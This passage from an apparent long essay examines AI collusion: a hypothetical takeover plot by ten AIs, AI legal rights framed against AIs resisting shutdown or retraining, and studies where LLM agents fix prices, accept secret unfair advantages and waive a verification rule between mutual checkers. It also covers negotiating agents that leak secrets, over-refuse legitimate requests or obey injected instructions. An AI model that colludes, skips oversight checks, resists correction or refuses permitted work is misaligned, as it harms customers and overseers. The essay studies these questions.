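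If the plot needs all ten AIs, a single report stops it. Whether an AI should join therefore depends on how likely the other nine are to keep quiet. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, all nine keep quiet only 39 per cent of the time. Joining is then worth 3.9, and reporting is the better choice. At 99 per cent each, joining is worth 9.1, which is more than reporting is worth. Joining and reporting are worth the same when each chance is about 91.5 per cent, so a little distrust can be enough to break up the plot.

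The government can also raise the reward. It has to pay only one informer, while the plotters have to satisfy all ten members. A reward of 12 makes reporting worth 10.8. To offer every member more than that, the plotters would need more than 108 units, and they have only 100 to share. Even if the plot is certain to succeed, no terms would make joining better than reporting for every member, though the argument assumes that such terms exist.

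The special means of trust could still make the plot work. AIs that treat their choices as linked would reason that if one of them reports, all ten will, and only one can collect the reward. Each would then have a one-in-ten chance of a reward worth 10.8, or 1.08 on average, compared with 10 from the plot. AIs that could read each other's code would recognise a would-be informer before telling it anything, so it would have nothing to report. These abilities matter far more to the argument than general intelligence, because ten brilliant AIs without them might still inform on each other.

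The calculation also changes greatly if the plot needs only nine of the ten AIs. Suppose it then has a 95 per cent chance of success without a warning, and the government has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping it if the tenth AI reports it. Joining is worth 9.5 units. The informer collects only if the government both survives and keeps its promise, which happens 18 per cent of the time, so the reward would have to exceed 52 units, more than half of everything the plotters hope to seize. When the plot needs all ten AIs, a report keeps the government in power and able to pay, but when it needs only nine, the government will probably fall despite the report.

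Adding more AIs does not always help prevent a plot. Suppose each of 100 AIs has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to take part. The chance that all 100 are willing is about 1 in 38,000, but if the plot needs only 60 of them, enough will almost certainly be willing. If the 100 are copies of one model, their choices are not independent, and the group may behave like a single AI.

The example also assumes that every AI wants as much control as possible. An AI with modest goals, such as a guarantee that nobody will delete it, might report a plot in return for very little and have no use for a tenth of the country. Whether AIs would gain more by taking over depends on what they want, and nobody knows what future misaligned systems will want.

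### Legal rights as a stake in human institutions

A government may struggle to make its promise to an AI informer believable. Today an AI is its owner's property, so the owner can take any money the AI is paid for information, and the AI cannot sue. People might also want to retrain an informer that turned out to be misaligned.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed a change that would help with this, although their aim is broader. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that sufficiently capable AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue over harms, as corporations can. Their reason is human safety, and they don't assume that AIs are conscious.

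Salib and Goldstein model humanity and a misaligned AI as two players. An AI company has reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has reason to prevent that. Each side gets 3,000 units if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

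A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Both sides gain from each trade and can trade again the next day. Suppose, for illustration, that a side that attacks alone gains 10 units, and each round of trade brings each side 4. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, so war is no longer the better choice.

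That result depends on the model's assumption that an attacker's total is 10 whenever it attacks. An AI that has already earned 8 from trade therefore loses those earnings if it goes to war. If it could keep them, it would end with 18 by attacking in the third round and only 12 by trading. The incentive to attack late is weaker if nobody knows which round will be the last, because an attacker then gives up future trade as well. Even so, mutual attack remains stable in the model, because each side will trade only if it expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early to show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

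They admit that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *44* (2025) that in that case there is no prisoner's dilemma to escape. Trade may last longer than expected, since even an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to do less valuable work and spend its own time on more valuable work. But if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy, keeping people alive could cost them more than human work was worth.

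The If Anyone Builds It website objects that, if there were several AIs, they could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation among other farmers as a thief. In the same way, AIs could keep their contracts with one another and still take everything that people own. Rights would give them a stake in having some system of property, but not necessarily one that includes people.

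That objection is strongest once AIs can enforce agreements among themselves. Until then, they can benefit from human courts, and an AI with savings in a human bank could lose that money if a plot failed. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights, such as not investing in weapons or political influence and not improving themselves without human oversight. They would not let AIs copy themselves freely, partly because many coordinated copies could undo the incentives that rights create.

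They also describe how rights could make things worse. An AI that is strong enough to be dangerous but still has reason to trade could use its earnings to become powerful enough to do without people. Without rights, it might have attacked earlier, when people had some chance of winning. The ten AIs present a similar problem, because the law that lets an informer keep its reward also lets the other nine save up for the plot.

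## Experiments on collusion among AI agents

The example of the ten plotters and their informer was hypothetical, but researchers have now put many real AI systems in situations where they could gain by cooperating at someone else's expense. These systems are much weaker than the superintelligences that Yudkowsky and Drexler argue about, but the experiments can still show whether AI agents with separate jobs drift into collusion, and what stops them once they have.

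### High prices without an agreement

Many pricing experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round they set their prices simultaneously, then see both prices and their own sales. If each seller maximizes its own profit given the other's price, both charge about $1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about $1.92 for each.

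Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two learning programs into this market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The programs used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table that scored every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. At first it often picked prices at random, but it relied on the scores more as they improved. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again, much as members of a cartel punish a cheat and then go back to cooperating.

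Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

Q-learning programs need long training and are easy for a competitor to exploit, so some economists doubted that companies would rely on them. Language models need no extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, and could keep notes and see the last 100 rounds. The researchers ran the market 42 times with two versions of the instructions, and neither version mentioned collusion. The first added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices averaged $1.69. The second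 repeated the importance of profit, and prices were even higher, with the sellers' combined profit close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers tried the second version on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged $1.79.

GPT-4 sometimes warned in its notes against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected its prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in its plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation.

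The wording of instructions also mattered in auctions, where collusion hurts the seller. Two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to about the item's full value. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value when their instructions pointed out that low bids bring larger profits, but only 0.6 per cent when the instructions pointed out that high bids win more often.

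*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied a market in which several buyers and sellers all post offers, and found that sellers colluded more when they could chat with one another. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran five such markets with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, giving the sellers a chat channel and a simulated boss who demanded higher margins. The competitive price was $90. After 20 rounds, the price was $97 in one market and between about $87 and $90.50 in the other four, so the chat and the boss together did not reliably produce a cartel.

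### What breaks the high prices

The two sellers in Fish and colleagues' main experiment were copies of one model with identical instructions. Real competitors differ more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences matter, mostly with a fairly small open-weight model from DeepSeek:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
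| Two alike, both told to value future profits | 22% |
| One values future profits, the other only the current round | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Adding a third seller did not help customers, but adding more eventually did. With five, the sellers never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. A difference in size between the two models barely affected the price, because the larger one tended to lead and the smaller one learned to follow.

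Keppo and colleagues call such collusion fragile, but their own test of a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, suggests it may be more robust. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 a monopolist would choose. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the average price to $2.00, and hiding the price history from one lowered it to $2.09. Collusion weakened by the researchers' measure, but both prices were still above the monopoly price.

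A plain instruction to avoid collusion worked far better on GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers then charged about $1.04, barely above cost. Such instructions have worked less well elsewhere. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that language models in a market with two products divided the trade, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested remedies in a similar market. According to Cahyono's summary, a written ban on collusion was unreliable, but a rule enforced by something outside the agents worked. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to tell its software to lower them.

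Using models from different makers is a natural precaution. Lee (2026) tested it in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using four sellers and the cheapest models from four developers. With that many sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. In the table, 0 per cent means that the sellers earned only what they would under competition, and 100 per cent means that they earned as much as a monopolist would.

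| Who ran the four sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds before almost holding them steady, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini sellers and earned more. Customers did best with one seller from each maker, perhaps partly because the GPT model kept changing its price, which made it hard for the others to settle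 on theirs.

Some of this is hard to call collusion. The four GPT sellers charged more than a monopolist would and earned slightly less than they would have under competition, so they were pricing badly. Even the profitable high prices in Lee's markets may owe more to inertia than to the threat of retaliation. Once those markets had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude 18 per cent. High prices hurt customers whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a regulator because breaking up a conspiracy will not help if there isn't one.

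### Agents that check each other's work

The council in the waterworks story depends on one system inspecting another, and prices provide little evidence about that. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied mutual inspection in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, published in September 2026. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work through a series of tasks. In the coding tasks, each agent tests a small program, decides whether it has a bug, and then judges whether the other agent got the right answer.

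Under the rules, an agent may accept the other's work only on the basis of that agent's complete log, a record of every step it took. But the agents can exchange only short messages, and the logs never fit, so an agent that follows the rules must reject the work. In the version Cahyono used, each message could hold 200 characters, while the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000.

The reward encourages agents to break the rule. Each agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's answer correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its answer correctly. When both answers are correct, the agents earn 20 points each if they accept each other's work and nothing if they both follow the rule. Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 94 per cent of runs both agents eventually waived the rule. Some pairs did so openly, like the Gemini agent in Cahyono's experiment that wrote, "let's agree to accept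 if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, an agent privately decided that a summary was good enough.

Cahyono's follow-up, published in October 2026, asked what would end the habit once it had formed. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs that had twice accepted each other's work, saved their memories at that point, and restarted the same pairs under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted without seeing a complete log:

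| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
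| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward evidently started the habit, since pairs that never had a reward never accepted each other's work. The habit continued after the reward was removed, even when every round opened with a notice that points were no longer available. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, but accepted the work anyway. The penalty clearly worked on only one of the three models, and only when a message explained it.

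In the runs where the reward stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance of unverified work, but only because the newcomer, a fresh copy with no memory, always rejected it. The old agent still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling the old GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner changed nothing. A round counted only if both agents accepted, so the old agent's behaviour did not show up in the count.

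If the reward continued, the newcomer usually picked up the habit too. Within five rounds, the newcomer and its experienced partner had twice accepted each other's work in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 for two new agents. DeepSeek pairs always did so, with or without an experienced partner. When the newcomer was another maker's model, the habit still returned in 69 of 90 runs, least often when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were paired.

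Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories stopped them from accepting unverified work every time, which supports Drexler's idea of using critics that cannot remember earlier reviews. Cahyono also tried deleting only the past messages, only the private notes or only the agents' stated reasons for their verdicts. In eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion, the agents still accepted unverified work, though sometimes much less often. The exception was GPT-6-Luna, which stopped completely when its past messages were deleted.

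The most reliable remedy was to fix the rule. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and planted faults in Bob's work. Agents with the old habit read the logs and accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. New agents made no such mistakes. This remedy did not require anyone to catch the agents misbehaving first or punish them.

### Collusion or common sense

That result raises doubt about whether the agents were colluding at all. Their situation resembles that of a building inspector who must read a 300-page file before approving anything, in an office that accepts only postcards. The inspector could obey the rule by rejecting every building, but the inspections would then be useless. Approving a building because the postcard sounds convincing would break the rule, but may well give the right answer more often. A conscientious inspector would ask for the rule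 to be changed, but Alice and Bob had no way to ask.

The agents were also rewarded for accurate verdicts, so neither could gain by hiding the other's mistakes. The engineer in Tirole's factory reports that faulty parts are sound in return for a favour. Alice and Bob mostly accepted correct work on weak evidence, which is careless but much less serious.

Cahyono's further tests of GPT-6-Luna, with ten pairs, fit this milder reading. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent a complete log, and said the partner would lose 10 points if it had not. Agents with the habit gave 60 answers, none of which was a lie. In another test, Bob admitted his answer might be wrong, reminded Alice that he had accepted her last one and asked her to return the favour. Alice accepted his wrong answer in only 2 of 27 cases. When the agents got a new rule they could satisfy, they mostly followed it.

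Cahyono thinks the habit began as a reasonable adaptation and that the real problem is its persistence. That seems right, because after the reward stopped, most of the agents ignored an explicit instruction to reject even though they had no points to gain by doing so. A council relying on such a critic would believe that somebody had read the planner's full calculations. This might do no harm if the planner were honest, but a dishonest planner would need only a plausible summary to get past the critic. The habit's persistence probably depends on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped almost ended the habit.

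These experiments show that a team of checkers can stop checking without anyone bribing them, and that the people in charge may cause this by writing a rule nobody can follow. They don't test the arrangement that would worry the council most, in which the planner and the critic each benefit when the other hides a serious flaw.

### An openly unfair offer

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered AI players in two four-player games a secret advantage, either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint that only the two of them would see. They told the players that the advantage was secret and unfair to the others. The rules allowed players to accept, and they could refuse without penalty. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the advantage took effect only if the partner also agreed.

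Ten of the twelve models accepted both kinds of advantage at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. In a sample of 40 explanations, GPT-4.1 often described the advantage as unfair and gave improving its chances of winning as its reason for accepting.

The models that had refused often accepted when the offer still gave two players private, exclusive access but no longer called this unfair. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hint 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49 per cent of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version. Someone who wants two systems to collude has no reason to call the offer unfair, so refusals of offers labelled unfair provide little reassurance.

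Changing the wording could also reduce collusion. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the advantage, the larger models accepted it at most 16 per cent of the time, though three of the four smallest still accepted it more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100 to 14 per cent, but the model still accepted the private channel every time.

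A partner's refusal could stop an alliance from forming. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but almost always chose Claude as its partner, and Claude turned it down, so only 3 per cent of the alliances GPT-4.1 sought went ahead. Drexler hopes a single defector will provide this kind of protection. Here the protection was partly luck, because a player that wanted an accomplice could have chosen a more willing one.

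Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play two games using the advantages they had accepted. In the first game, players lay cards face down, say what the cards are and may challenge the previous player's claim. After two players gained a private channel, they challenged claims 31 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Most of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In the second game, players gather apples and must keep a shared river clean. Players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning, and their scores levelled off while the allies' scores kept rising.

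When Zeng and Rudzicz left the card game's designer out of the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52 per cent and the smallest Qwen model's fell to zero, but most of the other models accepted as readily as before. Some of the behaviour, though not most of it, therefore fits the objection that bluffing is the point of the game and that a player might reasonably assume an advantage is allowed if the designer offers it.

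Agents that accept a means of colluding do not necessarily use it. In *Colosseum* (2026), Nakamura and colleagues gave some members of a cooperating team a secret channel and measured how far the team fell short of its best possible result. Most models showed some tendency to collude, but agents often planned to collude in their messages and then did not act on the plan, so the shared task suffered little. Monitoring only messages could therefore raise many false alarms. It would still be unwise to rely on agents failing to follow through, because current agents may simply be bad at carrying out joint plans.

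### From small games to stronger models

Much of this evidence comes from small or cheap models playing short games with a single score to maximise. The researchers chose the goals. None of these experiments involved a misaligned AI with a hidden aim of its own, or agents that could read each other's code, so they have little bearing on the argument about superintelligences. They are more relevant to the systems that companies might deploy now.

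Stronger models have not clearly behaved better. GPT-5.2 still overcharged two years after GPT-4 did, and GPT-5-mini charged more than the smaller DeepSeek model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has tried leading models in Vending-Bench, a longer and less artificial setting where each model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices.

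The drinks cost $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The incentive to cheat undermined the cartel, as the case for balancing AI systems would predict. But all three models had been willing to join it, and Sol's price was only one cent below the agreed minimum.

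Models from the same developer can differ a great deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. Collusion increased again with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. A buyer who has tested one model for collusion should therefore also test its successor.

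## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

The cartels in the vending test hurt simulated customers who had nobody to bargain for them. Real customers are starting to get AI agents that can help. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Google's "Ask for Me", which phones small businesses to ask about prices, and an agent from Pine AI, where Li works, that disputes people's bills. Large companies have always been able to pay skilled negotiators. If their customers had tireless AI negotiators, those customers might gain some of the countervailing power that Galbraith thought they could get only through unions, cooperatives or big retailers.

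A person with an agent can still lose in at least four ways:

- The other side has a better agent.
- The agent reveals something that weakens the person's position.
- The agent favours the company that made it or the platform it works on.
- The two agents settle too readily with each other.

Researchers have measured how much worse people do when a weaker agent bargains for them, and how often agents leak private information. There is little evidence on whether agents settle too readily, and the idea that they might favour their maker or a platform is so far mainly a fear.

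### What a better agent is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market in the company's San Francisco office where Claude models did all the trading. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat software without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

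The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets determined what people actually got, and employees didn't learn which one until they had filled in a survey.

Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than employees with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences when the median item sold for $12. In two of the markets, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller, for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good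 opportunities.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so they could compare the results. Seventeen preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But an ordinary customer would find it harder to judge, because they would see only one deal and never learn what a better agent could have got.

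Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less.

If everyone used the stronger model, much of the advantage would presumably cancel out, as it did for New Jersey's towns and unions once both had lawyers. But if some people couldn't afford it, everyone else would gain at their expense. The problem may also be worse than the experiment showed, since the traders were colleagues selling spare belongings and no company was trying to make money from them.

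### Knowing what the person wants

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so the company could check how well the agents had inferred their tastes.

An agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61 per cent of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while tossing a coin would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent could still bargain skilfully for a book its person didn't want. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. The same problem arose in the earlier experiment, when an agent bought an employee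 the exact snowboard he already owned.

The company then reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Telling the other side too much

Developers train chat models to help whoever is talking to them, but in a negotiation that person is the opponent. Suppose a woman is asking $15,000 for her used car and tells her agent to keep secret that she would take $12,000. A buyer asks what the lowest price is, and the agent helps the buyer by answering "$12,000".

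Li and Shi built a test from situations like this one. An agent failed if it revealed a secret, gave in to pressure, or hinted that its principal was in a hurry. It also failed if it put the secret into a document it was drafting, or gave away confidential facts about somebody else, such as the names of witnesses to an incident. Refusing its principal's reasonable requests counted as a failure too, because otherwise an agent that refused to do anything would have got a perfect score.

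Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20 per cent of trials, one did somewhat worse, and three failed in 54 to 75 per cent. The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent of trials but leaked in only 3 per cent. The nine better models refused in 14 per cent and leaked in 12 per cent. In situations the researchers wrote later, the better models refused less but leaked in 18 per cent of trials. GPT-5, one of the models that refused too much, failed in 93 per cent of the later trials.

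An agent that refuses too much is a nuisance, but its owner can see that it isn't working and make the phone call instead. Leaks are harder to notice, because few people will read every message their agent sends.

Li and Shi tried two remedies: adding seven loyalty rules to the agent's instructions and giving small models extra training. Neither produced an agent that both kept secrets reliably and did what its principal asked, and reducing one kind of failure increased the other.

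Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, took the standard of good conduct from American agency law, which requires people who act for others to be loyal, stay within their authority, keep confidences, be candid and be diligent. Liu had 17 open-weight models each negotiate 1,435 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, against a fixed program that exploited any weakness it learned about. To succeed, a model had to reach an acceptable deal, or walk away if there wasn't one, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

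The best model succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios and the worst in 6 per cent. A simple program that followed fixed rules succeeded in 92 per cent, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach. Judging agents by how often they closed a deal would have counted those agreements as successes.

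Most models revealed their principal's limit much more often than they broke it. Depending on the model, they accepted terms beyond the limit in 1 to 26 per cent of scenarios and told the opponent the limit in 2 to 80 per cent. Even the model with the best overall score revealed limits. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 and added that the customer would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The company gave her $145. From her side, the agent had followed its instructions, and she would not be able to tell from the result that she could have got more.

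To measure the harm from such mistakes, Liu took the first message that two of the models sent and added a sentence revealing the limit. In negotiations where the models would otherwise have reached a deal without revealing it, their principals lost about 30 per cent of the available gain. That is close to a worst case, because the program always exploited a revealed limit, whereas current AI negotiators often fail to use an opponent's limit even when they know it. Leaks will presumably do more harm as AI negotiators improve.

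The models also obeyed instructions planted in an opponent's message, such as a fake "compliance check" demanding a passport number and home address, in 5 to 57 per cent of cases. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and limited how much the tested models could reason before answering, so the best agents available today may well do better. Better instructions would not clearly solve the problem. When Liu gave one model the loyalty rules from Li and Shi's test, it committed fewer breaches, but it reached a deal in only 26 per cent of scenarios instead of 59, and its success rate fell by 7 percentage points.

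### Agents that go easy or serve somebody else

An overly agreeable agent, or one whose developer rewarded it for closing deals, might accept terms that the person it represents would have refused. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a student project in which simulated agents reached agreement more than 90 per cent of the time and walked away only 5 per cent of the time. A supervising program then approved just 56 per cent of the agreements, but it was choosing the best of several offers, so many of the deals it rejected may have been good.

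*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites somewhat better evidence, a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which language models bargaining with people, rather than with each other, conceded on trades where a person would have held out. Two agents that meet often might also learn to go easy on each other, as opposing lawyers can. The price-fixing experiments make this plausible, but the agents in them overcharged customers to benefit the businesses they worked for, whereas an agent that goes easy on its opponent fails the person it represents. Researchers could look for this failure by having the same people bargain for the same goods themselves and comparing the results, but Project Deal did not include such a comparison.

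Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine AI agents that negotiate for writers and musicians over who may use their work and at what price. These agents could help people who sell too little to justify paying a human negotiator. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that the agents might collude, fall into conflict or fail to coordinate, and propose legal and technical supervision to correct these problems. They predict these harms but haven't measured them.

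An agent could favour its maker or the platform that supplies it. Suppose an online marketplace gives its customers free buying agents and takes 10 per cent of every sale. If an agent bargains a $1,000 sofa down to $800, the customer saves $200 and the marketplace loses $20 in commission. The marketplace could end up with an agent that favours it, without programming the agent to cheat, by choosing whichever of two versions brings in more revenue.

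None of the bargaining experiments tested for this bias. In Project Deal, one company's models represented everybody, but the company had no stake in the prices. The bias could also arise without any commercial motive. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, so an agent might conceivably trust an opponent more if both were built on the same model. Nobody has shown that this affects a negotiation.

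### A mediator that both sides confide in

The car seller was right to keep her minimum price secret. But secrecy also prevents good deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, and it can make the deals that buyers and sellers do reach worse for both. For example, a seller may be happy to deliver this week and a buyer may badly need the goods by then, yet neither mentions it for fear of seeming eager.

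Yang and Nyarko tested a remedy that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested in 1985. The two parties first make a deal in the ordinary way. A neutral outsider then interviews each of them in confidence and proposes a new deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

In one experiment, 344 people negotiated the sale of a web address in pairs by text chat. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner. In half of the experiment, the pair's deal was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed, then drafted a new deal from both interviews.

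Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The new deal kept the same price in 73 pairs and instead added terms that few people had thought to negotiate, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the technical transfer. People who had the mediator were more satisfied with the final deal, rating it 5.64 out of 7 on average compared with 4.90 for those who did not, and thought the deal was fairer.

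A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it until the price is settled, since the seller could otherwise hold out for more. After that, the seller can't use the deadline to reopen the price without the buyer's consent, so the buyer can safely mention it. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment with a similar pattern. Suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best for a project. When asked before the auction, 42 per cent recommended it, but 94 per cent of winning suppliers recommended it once the price was fixed.

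Older software for improving finished deals was much less successful. In one study of 163 pairs whose deals could have been better for both sides, only 21 improved theirs. With that software, people had to renegotiate, whereas the language model wrote a new deal for them to accept or reject.

The improvement in satisfaction may not all come from better terms. The people without a mediator were not interviewed, and some of the others may have just liked the attention or the offer of a "win-win" deal. The web address was fictional, the largest possible bonus was $3, and the researchers measured how people felt about the terms without checking what the terms were worth. People who knew from the start that a mediator was coming might also bargain differently, for instance by saving a concession for the second round.

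Still, cooperation serves the people represented in this case. In Project Deal the agents could bind their owners without asking, while here each person could refuse and keep the original deal. A mediator that tried to favour one side would still need the other side to accept its proposal. Being able to refuse protects people only as well as they understand what they are accepting, but many would rather have that choice even if it leads to worse results. In another 2026 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, by Zhu and colleagues, people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when they let the AI negotiate for them.

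### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are *fiduciaries*, meaning the law requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin developed the idea of *information fiduciaries*, which would extend such duties to businesses that people trust with sensitive information. For a bargaining agent, the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies it, since nobody can sue the agent. The marketplace with the free buying agents could then face a lawsuit if it chose the version that let customers overpay.

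The main objection to treating companies as fiduciaries for their users comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen. They argued in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users when it also owes a duty to shareholders who want it to make money from those users. They feared that the fiduciary label would do little except delay stronger regulation of how companies are structured. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen had confused a company's duties with those of its managers. For example, a bank that manages a family's trust fund must be loyal to the family, even though the bank's directors answer to its shareholders.

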